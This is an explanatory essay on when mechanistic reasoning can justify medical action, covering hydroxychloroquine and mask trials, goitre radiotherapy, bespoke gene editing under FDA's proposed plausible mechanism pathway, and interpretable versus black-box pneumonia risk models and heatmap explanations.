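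This reasoning had gaps from the start. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) point out that the concentrations needed in the laboratory were higher than those of free drug in the blood of malaria patients, although the drug might accumulate in the lungs. Small animal studies found no benefit. In *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should ideally demonstrate each step of a mechanism in several relevant types of cell and several species, at doses a patient could tolerate. They should also consider everything else the drug does. Mycophenolic acid inhibits the related MERS virus in the laboratory, and some patients received it. But it also suppresses the immune system, and infected marmosets that received it died at a higher rate than untreated ones.

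The first results for hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19 patients seemed encouraging. In a trial of 62 people in Wuhan, pneumonia improved in 81% of those given the drug and 55% of the others. A small French study also reported a benefit, but it left out six treated patients, including some who had deteriorated. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of the drug in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June.

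By then, a large British trial called RECOVERY had found no reduction in deaths among hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine. Between 25 March and 5 June 2020, it enrolled 11,197 people. A website randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, with two patients on usual care alone for every one on a given drug. Doctors and patients knew who was taking what, but this can hardly have affected the count of deaths. Within 28 days, 421 of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (27.0%), compared with 790 of the 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The ratio of the death rates was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. The additional deaths may have been due to chance, but the drug is unlikely to have reduced mortality by more than about 3%. Patients who received it were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days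 (59.6% compared with 62.9%).

Defenders of hydroxychloroquine argued that hospital patients received it too late, since antiviral drugs work best early in an infection. The objection is reasonable, and the evidence on early treatment is weaker than the evidence from hospitals. A trial of 491 outpatients found no significant benefit. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* found no evidence of fewer hospital admissions or deaths among high-risk people treated at home, but it closed early and recorded few of either. Participants given the drug felt better two days sooner, but they knew they were taking it, and only about a tenth of the participants tested had the virus.

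Doctors have a reason to raise the dose of a drug that works in the laboratory only at unusually high concentrations, but higher doses may have been dangerous. *Current COVID-19 treatments* describes a trial of chloroquine in which 16 of 41 patients on a high dose died within 13 days, compared with 6 of 40 on a low dose. The trial was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Many trials of weak ideas

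*The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the conflicting results partly to researchers testing so many treatments on the basis of weak mechanistic evidence. By late 2020, a public register listed 2,302 randomised trials for COVID-19, including 168 of hydroxychloroquine. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of a significant result, so 2,000 such trials would produce about 100 significant results.

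A good mechanism makes a positive trial more believable, because the proportion of positive results that are false depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose that 1,000 trials each test a different drug, that five of the drugs work, and that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About four trials will correctly identify a useful drug, and about 50 will produce a significant result for a useless one. Roughly half of those 50 will make the drug look harmful, because the usual test counts differences in either direction, which leaves about 25 false successes and four real ones. If researchers screened the mechanisms more carefully beforehand, so that 200 of the 1,000 drugs worked, there would be about 20 false successes and 160 real ones.

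This argument explains the general confusion better than the case of hydroxychloroquine. The paper counts only 11 published randomised trials of the drug, so chance would produce about half a false result on average, counting both directions. The paper also discusses an American study of 2,541 patients, in which hydroxychloroquine seemed to reduce the risk of death by 66%. It calls these patients randomised, but doctors had chosen their treatments. The p-value was below 0.001, so confounding is a much more likely explanation for the result than chance.

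Later experiments showed that hydroxychloroquine blocks the virus in monkey kidney cells but not in human lung cells. The drug reduces acidity, and in the kidney cells the virus depends on an enzyme that works only in acidic surroundings. In lung cells it uses another enzyme, which does not need acid. According to the paper, such negative evidence is more reliable than positive evidence, because one broken link defeats an argument, while a working link cannot establish it. This holds for a single pathway, but the drug also reduces inflammation and might have helped in that way. The lung-cell experiments were published in July 2020, after RECOVERY had announced its result. They required only cells and a few weeks, so researchers could have done them before starting hundreds of trials.

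### Face masks and the timing of exposure

When infected people breathe, talk or cough, they release particles of many sizes. In still air, a droplet 100 microns wide (a tenth of a millimetre) falls from head height to the floor in several seconds. A 10-micron particle takes about eight minutes, and a 1-micron particle about half a day. Large droplets therefore mainly endanger people nearby, while smaller particles, called aerosols, can spread through a room and remain after the infected person has left. An N95 respirator filters aerosols better than a surgical mask and fits more tightly to the face.

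Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, argues that anyone designing a mask trial has to assume something about how the infection spreads. If it spreads mainly in droplets, staff need protection only when they are close to a sick patient. If it spreads in aerosols, or from people without symptoms, staff may catch it when their masks are off. A trial in which staff wear masks only near patients known to be ill could then miss a real difference between the two devices it compares.

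Two trials compared masks with respirators among health workers. In Beijing, MacIntyre and others (2013) assigned 1,669 hospital workers to surgical masks for the whole shift, respirators for the whole shift, or respirators only during high-risk procedures. Respiratory illness, defined by symptoms, affected 17.1% of those in surgical masks, 11.8% of those who wore respirators part of the time and 7.2% of those who wore them throughout. In the United States, Radonovich (2019) led a trial at 137 outpatient sites in which staff wore their masks or respirators within 1.83 metres of patients with a suspected or confirmed respiratory illness. The researchers had assumed that droplets were the main route of infection. Laboratory tests confirmed influenza in 8.2% of the respirator group and 7.2% of the mask group, a difference that chance could explain.

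Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, rated the American trial at low risk of bias in every category and the Beijing trial at unclear risk in two. Its checklist includes randomisation and missing data, but not whether staff wore the devices when they were likely to be exposed. Either trial could therefore have had a serious design flaw despite its ratings.

The American result gives an estimate of how large this flaw would have to be. The overall reduction in infections is the share that staff catch while wearing their devices, multiplied by the proportion of those that a respirator prevents compared with a mask. According to the trial's confidence interval, respirators lowered the influenza rate by at most half a percentage point, or about 7% of the cases in the mask group. If respirators halve the risk during use, staff caught at most about one infection in seven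 while wearing them. That is possible, because outpatient staff are also exposed to influenza from colleagues, at home and from patients without obvious symptoms. But if most of them caught it at home, wearing respirators throughout the working day would not have helped much either.

The Beijing trial also supports respirators less strongly than the figures on symptoms suggest. Staff knew which device they were wearing, which may have affected their behaviour and what they reported. Laboratory tests found a viral infection in 2.2% of those who wore respirators throughout and 3.3% of those in surgical masks, a difference that was not significant. The difference in bacteria was larger (9.0% compared with 21.0%) and harder to attribute to what staff reported, but people can carry bacteria without being ill. Counts in *Surface disinfection and protective masks for SARS‐CoV‐2 and other respiratory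 viruses* show only six confirmed cases of influenza in the whole trial. Ratnayake accepts that the results for viruses did not differ and suggests that the researchers were unlucky.

Cochrane's 2023 review covered 19 randomised trials of masks. It concluded that their effects were uncertain and that the true effect might differ from its estimates. It did not conclude that masks do not work. To compare masks with respirators, the review combined the two respirator groups from Beijing. Ratnayake thinks that separating them might have shown a significant benefit of continuous use. This is plausible for symptoms, but six cases of influenza are too few to show much about influenza, however they are grouped.

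The same kind of argument could excuse almost any disappointing trial, and defenders of hydroxychloroquine used it when they objected to the timing and dose. Ratnayake's proposal is more useful before a trial than after it, because researchers can then state which route of infection they assume and choose a design that would work even if they are wrong. They also have to consider how participants will behave. In an Australian trial among parents of sick children, at most 31% were still wearing their masks as instructed by the fifth day, and some slept unmasked in the same room as the child. Such a trial can show whether advice to wear masks works in families, but not whether a mask protects someone who wears it.

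### Counting unknown harms

The earlier decision rule compared the benefit of acting if the mechanism is right with the harm if it is wrong. However, a treatment can work as predicted and still do harm by another route, as the heart-rhythm drugs did. Let *p* be the probability that the account is right, *B* the benefit if it is, *K* the known cost, and *q* the probability of a hidden harm of size *S*. Acting is better than doing nothing when

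*pB* > *K* + *qS*.

For front sleeping, *K* seemed to be zero. Suppose, generously, that lying on the back caused one baby in 20,000 to choke to death, and that front sleeping was certain to prevent it. If the hidden harm of front sleeping was one death in 1,000 babies, the advice was justified only if the probability of that harm was below 5%. It would have been hard to be that confident that a change affecting a baby's breathing for hours every night was safe.

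Unexpected benefits and harms do not cancel out for healthy babies. Nearly all of these babies survive anyway, so an unexpected harm can take far more lives than an unexpected benefit can save. The rule therefore favoured leaving babies in their usual position until someone had compared deaths between the two positions, even though the new advice was free.

COVID-19 patients in hospital had much more to gain, since about a quarter of them died, but hydroxychloroquine was unlikely to work. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* cites an analysis of 834 drug candidates, fewer than 2% of which reached the market outside the field their makers had intended. If the drug had a 2% chance of working and would then save five patients in a hundred, the expected gain would be one life per thousand patients, and a 2% chance of an equally large hidden harm would cancel it. This is a reason against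 routine use, but not against a trial.

Urgency was a reason to start the RECOVERY trial quickly. It took just over ten weeks to produce a result on hydroxychloroquine, and it also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020) estimate in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* that the trial's speed probably saved at least 200 hospital patients in Britain. Doctors who gave unproven drugs outside a trial took similar risks with their patients and learned much less.

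The case for respirators is stronger when a dangerous infection may be spreading through the air of a hospital. Engineers can measure how well a respirator filters particles, staff can take it off, and a large hidden harm seems less likely than with a drug. Even a modest chance of preventing severe illness can then outweigh the discomfort and expense. A modest chance is less likely to justify a long-term requirement during outbreaks of a mild illness, when *B* is smaller and millions of people have to wear respirators. Hospitals could also protect people while finding out whether masks or respirators work better. They could randomly assign each ward's staff to wear one or the other for the whole shift, with enough staff in the trial to compare confirmed infections.

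## When a mechanism stands in for a trial: goitre and personal gene editing

People acted on the mechanisms behind front sleeping and hydroxychloroquine while those mechanisms still had gaps. Howick's example of a mechanism without obvious gaps concerns goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland. A treatment made for a single patient is a harder case because nobody can run an ordinary randomised trial of it.

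### Shrinking a goitre

A goitre is an enlarged thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck. A large one can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and doctors can deliver it as radioactive iodine, which the thyroid absorbs. Howick argues that anyone who knows this can conclude that the treatment will help the patient breathe.

The argument has only three steps. Radiation shrinks the gland, a smaller gland presses less on the windpipe, and air moves more easily through a wider windpipe. Researchers had established the first step by treating patients and measuring their goitres. The other two follow from simple mechanics. When air flows smoothly through a tube, the resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so a windpipe 10% wider offers about a third less resistance. Air flows less smoothly in a real windpipe, which changes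 the figure but not the direction of the effect.

The argument for heart-rhythm drugs also had three links, but the last relied on a correlation between extra heartbeats and sudden death. In the goitre argument, the obstruction causes the patient's difficulty breathing.

We cannot work out from the mechanics of airflow whether radiotherapy might damage nearby tissue or make some goitres grow. Howick relies on comparative clinical studies to show that severe side effects and paradoxical responses are unlikely. Outcome evidence therefore supports the claims that the treatment shrinks goitres and that it is safe, and the mechanism adds only the short inference from a smaller gland to easier breathing.

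Bonnema and others ran a trial anyway and published it in 2008. The treatment relieved the pressure on the windpipe, and patients breathed in more easily. Howick considers this unsurprising and asks whether the trial was ethical. But he notes in a footnote that radiotherapy makes the thyroid swell briefly. By the same mechanics, breathing should get worse before it gets better. For a patient whose windpipe is almost closed, the size and timing of the swelling may matter more than the eventual improvement, and neither can be worked out from the argument. Doctors can learn both by measuring the breathing of patients they treat, without withholding treatment from anyone.

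### How many treatments are like parachutes

In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock review in the *British Medical Journal*. They had searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none, and they suggested that people who insist on randomised trials should volunteer for a parachute trial. Doctors have since defended treatments that have never had a randomised trial by comparing them to parachutes.

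Parachutes show that a randomised trial is sometimes unnecessary, but they are a poor example of relying on a mechanism alone. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, and almost everyone who uses one lives. As with smoking and lung cancer, the difference is so large that confounding is unlikely to explain it, and the Oxford ranking already allows for such dramatic effects.

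Few treatments have effects this large. In 2018, a group that included the oncologist Vinay Prasad examined medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Randomised trials had tested many of these practices, and only some of the trials had found a clear benefit. A doctor's confidence that a treatment obviously works is therefore not enough to show that its effect is as large as a parachute's.

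Robert Yeh and colleagues replied the same year with a joke of their own, a trial that randomly assigned 23 people to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack from an aircraft parked on the ground. Nobody was hurt. A real trial can go wrong in the same way if the patients in most danger refuse to risk going without treatment and only those in little danger take part. A reader has to know how a fall injures people to see that the result does not apply at 4,000 metres.

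Goitre radiotherapy has a much smaller effect than a parachute, but its mechanism is about as direct. Other treatments that remove an obstruction, such as pulling food out of a choking child's throat, are similarly direct. Most drugs are not, because they act on many parts of the body. Gene editing falls somewhere in between. It can correct the exact fault that causes a disease, but it may also alter other genes or provoke the immune system.

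### A treatment for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with severe carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver converts the ammonia into urea through the urea cycle. The enzyme CPS1 carries out the first step. Without it, ammonia can build up within days of birth and damage the brain. Doctors restrict protein, give drugs that remove nitrogen by another route, use dialysis in a crisis and may eventually transplant a liver. According to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half of the babies who fall ill as newborns still die in early infancy.

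KJ had a variant, Q335X, in the gene for the enzyme. A single wrong letter of DNA creates a stop signal partway through the gene, so cells make an incomplete enzyme from it. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues in Philadelphia designed a base editor, a molecule that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. A short piece of RNA guides it to the right place. They packed this guide and the instructions for making the editor into tiny fatty particles that travel to the liver.

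The team developed the treatment in about six months. They tried it on cells carrying the variant, checked its safety in animals, and looked for where else in the genome the guide might lead the editor. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that it edited 42% of liver cells in mice. KJ received his first infusion in February 2025, at about seven months old, with 0.1 milligrams of RNA per kilogram of body weight. The low dose let his doctors watch for a bad reaction before they gave him more. They gave him triple that dose about three weeks later and a third infusion in April.

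In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ tolerated more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of his nitrogen-removing drug. He also recovered from viral infections, which can cause a dangerous rise in ammonia. The team reported no serious side effects.

His survival is weak evidence that the treatment worked. He had already lived through the first seven months, when many of the deaths occur, so he had an advantage like that of Louis's patients who were first bled late in their illness. The changes in his diet and medicine are better evidence, because a child who inherits a faulty enzyme does not normally grow out of it. However, his doctors knew he had received the treatment when they made those changes, and infants' protein needs change as they grow. The doctors also did not sample his liver to count the edited cells, because that would have been too risky, so the direct evidence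 that the editor reached its target came from laboratory tests and animals. The evidence makes some benefit likely but leaves its size and duration uncertain.

Doctors did not need certainty to treat an infant in this much danger. But the right comparison was with continued care and a possible liver transplant, not certain death.

### The conditions for approval

In November 2025, two leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for approving treatments like KJ's. Prasad, who had worked on the parachute study, now ran the agency's centre for biological products. Katten's *Unlocking Bespoke Product Approvals* describes the pathway as a route for diseases with a well-defined biological cause when a randomised trial is not feasible. The agency's draft guidance, issued in February 2026, focused on gene editing and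 on drugs that act on RNA, including antisense drugs, short strands that bind to a patient's RNA and change how cells use it.

FDA listed five main conditions:

1. The developer has identified the abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that cause or on the biological pathway close to it.
3. Good records show how the disease progresses in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
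5. For traditional approval, patients improve in their symptoms or the course of their disease, or in a biomarker that researchers have already shown to predict a benefit.

The last condition requires outcome evidence, so the name of the pathway is a little misleading. The mechanism and the records of untreated patients replace the randomised control group. A company must still meet the legal standard of substantial evidence that its treatment works, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *New Frontier*. One well-controlled study with supporting evidence can be enough, according to a statement by the health secretary in BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*. That study may be the first in which anyone receives the treatment, as McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out. The agency also recommends observing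 patients for a time before treating them, so that each patient's condition can be compared before and after treatment.

Doctors who bled patients for pneumonia could not have met these conditions. They had no independent evidence for the cause they were treating, whereas a laboratory can put a genetic variant into healthy cells and see whether the enzyme fails. They also had no way to check that a bleeding had corrected the humours. Since doctors bled most patients with serious inflammation, they had little idea how the disease progressed without treatment. Few followed their patients systematically until Louis began counting outcomes.

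The records of untreated patients matter most when a study is very small. Suppose three patients receive a new treatment and all survive. If 95% of untreated patients die, three survivors would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. If half die, it would happen once in eight. If ordinary care has improved since doctors collected the records, so that only 30% now die, it would happen about once in three. The same result could therefore be nearly conclusive or almost worthless, depending on how well researchers know what would have happened without the treatment.

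### From one patient to many

A separate trial for every genetic variant would be impractical. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), Makary and Prasad gave the example of a disease with 150 mutations that might need 150 different treatments. Peter Marks, Prasad's predecessor, had raised the same problem in 2024, joking that companies could not visit the agency three billion times a year, once for each letter in the genome.

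In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, on how a single licence could cover a family of gene-editing treatments. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* explains that a developer would set limits on how versions of a product may differ. Two versions might use different guides but the same editor and particles. Analysts quoted in the article expect that if the developer could show that the versions behave predictably, later ones would depend mainly on laboratory evidence.

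The case for these later versions depends most on the mechanism, because patients may receive them before anyone has measured the outcome of that exact treatment. Inferring safety from an earlier version is reasonable for the parts the two share. If the particles reach the liver safely with one guide, they will probably do so with another that is almost identical chemically. The inference is weaker for unintended edits, because the guide determines where the editor goes. A new guide may lead it to new places in the genome even if the old guide had a good safety record, so developers would need to search for such places with each new guide.

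The agency therefore plans to keep collecting data after approval. OncoDaily's *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway" Marks a Major Turning Point* lists unintended edits, immune reactions, effects on a child's development and late complications as things to monitor. If a treatment turns out to be less safe or effective than it seemed, the agency may withdraw it. Withdrawal protects future patients, but it cannot reverse an edit in someone already treated. An antisense drug is easier to stop because its effect wears off. Most applications FDA has received to test individual treatments are for antisense drugs, according to RAPS (2025).

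Both guidance documents are drafts that bind neither the agency nor companies, and the second is open for comment until 27 November 2026. Makary and Prasad left the agency in the spring, but their successors have continued the work. BioSpace names two companies that might benefit, Beam Therapeutics and Prime Medicine, whose relevant products are still in early trials. Beam's trial covers several of the mutations that cause phenylketonuria, in which the body cannot break down one component of protein. Prime's treatment corrects a common cause of Wilson disease, in which copper accumulates in the body.

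### Arguments over the pathway

Supporters argue that the usual rules leave patients with very rare diseases without treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA's New "Plausible Mechanism Pathway" and Other Initiatives To Expedite Approval* (2025) reports that a former director of FDA's drug centre said the current approach was failing, and that the standard randomised trial and test of statistical significance were unsuited to such small groups. The agency had sometimes accepted other evidence, but companies could not predict when it would. If no company can afford to develop a treatment under the rules, demanding a better trial produces neither evidence nor a treatment.

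Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups worry the conditions are still too strict, because many rare diseases lack well-characterised records of untreated patients. These records are hardest to collect for the rarest diseases, which have the fewest patients to observe. But dropping the requirement for them would remove the comparison that a small study needs to show anything. Researchers could instead start collecting records before a treatment exists and combine them across countries, as ISPE (2026) recommends.

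Selective reporting could also make these treatments look better than they are. If 20 children with a disease that kills half its patients each received a different useless treatment, about ten would survive, and their doctors would have ten apparent successes to describe. Readers could discount these only if they also heard about the other ten. Doctors could prevent this by registering every such treatment before giving it and publishing the result whatever happened. The researchers who tested lorcainide did not publish their results for thirteen years.

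The most serious disagreement is about which diseases the pathway should cover. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support its use for treatments that only one or a few people need. They note that, under the February draft, developers should explain why a randomised trial is not feasible. But Makary and Prasad had written that the pathway would also be available for some common diseases, and another senior official later said that the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Lynch and Joffe also object that the agency announced the policy in a journal article before publishing a draft for formal comment.

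Their concern about common diseases is well founded. When thousands of people have the same disease, researchers can run a randomised trial. Common diseases also seldom have a single cause, such as a faulty gene, that a laboratory can confirm. In the 1980s, cardiologists could have claimed that encainide and flecainide met most of the conditions. They knew how heart-attack survivors fared, they could check on a monitor that the drugs suppressed extra beats, and many of them believed that those beats caused sudden death.

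## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Doctors also act on predictions from computer models, often without knowing how the models make them. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients after a simpler model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it.

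### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the decision. The project measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. On a different set, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

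The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

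The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule because a cruder method had, though nobody found the rule inside the network. They knew how to fix that fault, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but decided not to use it because they could not tell what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

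### Why accuracy could not reveal the fault

Researchers usually test a model on patients it has not seen. In the larger set, they trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. But both groups had received the same kinds of treatment, so asthmatic patients in the test group also tended to survive. The models estimated

P(death | asthma, usual care),

while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

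P(death | asthma, care at home).

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the death rate among the test patients, and its average squared error is 0.0475, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. A corrected model that predicts 25% has an error of 0.0875, so fixing the fault nearly doubles the measured error. As in the Leipzig bloodletting counts, doctors' choices about treatment had shaped the data, and more patients of the same kind would not have helped.

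### What reading the model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates a score for each patient as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each xⱼ is one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points that fact adds to or subtracts from the score. The last sum covers ten pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so one more point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An expert can look at each curve and redraw it.

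This model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana said in his 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. It again rated asthma as protective. It also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone changes the model's curves.

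The asthma curve shows that the model subtracts points from a patient's risk score for having asthma. This alone does not mean that anything is wrong. The model also subtracts points when nobody has measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, which makes sense because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The asthma curve became a reason not to use the model only because someone knew how hospitals treat asthma and what the model was for. A reader without that knowledge might have taken the curve as evidence that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

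People can also easily invent explanations for a curve. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they add that the second jump may be an artefact. They warn against reading the curves as causal. Their account of asthma needs similar caution, since they don't report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how much it helped. If these patients also came to hospital earlier, when their pneumonia was milder, intensive care explains only part of their low risk.

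The researchers did not have to confirm the explanation before correcting the rule. Admitting an asthmatic patient unnecessarily costs money and carries some risk of infection, but wrongly sending one home may be fatal, so even a modest probability that the explanation was right justified the correction. Rejecting the whole network had a greater downside, because a less accurate model misjudges more patients. Caruana and colleagues do not estimate how many more.

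### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require accurate models to be explainable. Besides aspirin, he cited lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilise mood without knowing for certain how it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Doctors also adjust treatments for age or other illnesses in ways they often cannot fully explain. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is so incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients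 makes up for the lost accuracy.

Caruana (2017) took the opposite view in a lecture. He said that a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

London denied that the asthma case shows a need for readable models. He argued that the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go without that care. He recommended restricting each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also said that before hospitals adopt a model, trials should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. He warned that readability may lead doctors to treat a model's associations as causes.

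The later model was both accurate and readable on the pneumonia data, so choosing between the two turned out to be unnecessary. London's wider argument is persuasive, but the accuracy figures from the 1990s were not the kind of validation he asks for.

### Which test would have caught it

Most of the usual tests would have missed the fault. Records from a second hospital would have shown the same pattern if it had also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Checking the predictions for asthmatic patients separately would have shown that they were correct. Researchers could have run the model on new patients without showing doctors the results, but those with asthma would still have received intensive care and survived. London suggests that a model with detailed records of treatment would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This would work only if enough asthmatic patients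 had gone without intensive care, and those doctors sent home were probably the mildest cases.

A randomised trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the harm, but perhaps only to someone looking for it. Suppose each group had 1,000 patients, including 50 with asthma, and the model sent home all 50 in its group. With the risks in the earlier example, 12 or 13 of them would die instead of two or three. About 110 patients in each group would die anyway, so ten more deaths could easily be due to chance, and a benefit to other patients could hide them. Comparing only the asthmatic patients would probably show the harm, but asthma was just one of 46 recorded facts. About ten people would also have died to provide the evidence, whereas reading the rule put no patient at risk.

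*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends another check that doesn't require reading the model, which is to ask what decision a tool changes and how its developers defined what it predicts. The pneumonia models predicted death under usual care, and hospitals would have used them to change that care. Anyone who knew both facts would have had reason to worry about every group that received special treatment. They would still have needed to read the model, or test it on each group, to find out which groups' risk it underestimated.

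### Explanations of single predictions

Other philosophers have replied to London that a model should be judged by how patients fare when doctors use it, and that patients may do better with a less accurate model if their doctors can understand it. Researchers can test whether explanations help doctors in this way.

The readable pneumonia model calculates its predictions from the same curves that people read. For neural networks that interpret X-rays, developers usually compute an explanation after the prediction, often as a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

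Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations of single predictions give false reassurance. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives technical reasons for this worry. Such explanations only approximate what the model computed, a small change to the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A heatmap may also highlight a pen mark or a surgical staple that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that when a heatmap highlights a plausible spot, doctors may infer a mechanism that is not there.

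*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients on their own and six with a model's predictions, and were randomly assigned to see those predictions with or without heatmaps. For three of the six, the researchers used models deliberately trained to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

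On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps' small advantage with the biased models may have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and even at the top of that range they would have offset less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The Hospitalist reports that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told the same publication that her team had expected the faults in the heatmaps to be obvious.

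The study was an online survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34), so clinicians treating real patients may behave differently. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy to argue that verification is a more reliable safeguard than explanation. The study supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that explanations made clinicians less accurate, because accuracy fell at least as far without them.

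The heatmaps contained evidence of the fault, as the asthma rule had. But the pneumonia researchers read a general rule before anyone used the model on patients, and had time to ask why it was there. The clinicians had to recognise from single images that a model was responding to age, while making a diagnosis.

### What later studies found

Research since then has given mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they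 also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Explanations may make people follow advice more often without helping them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that written explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Taken at face value, these figures mean that explanations improve decisions overall whenever the advice is right more than about a third of the time. A study of a mostly accurate model could therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they don't help people notice its errors.

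Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing a model's answer and 48.8% of the time after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

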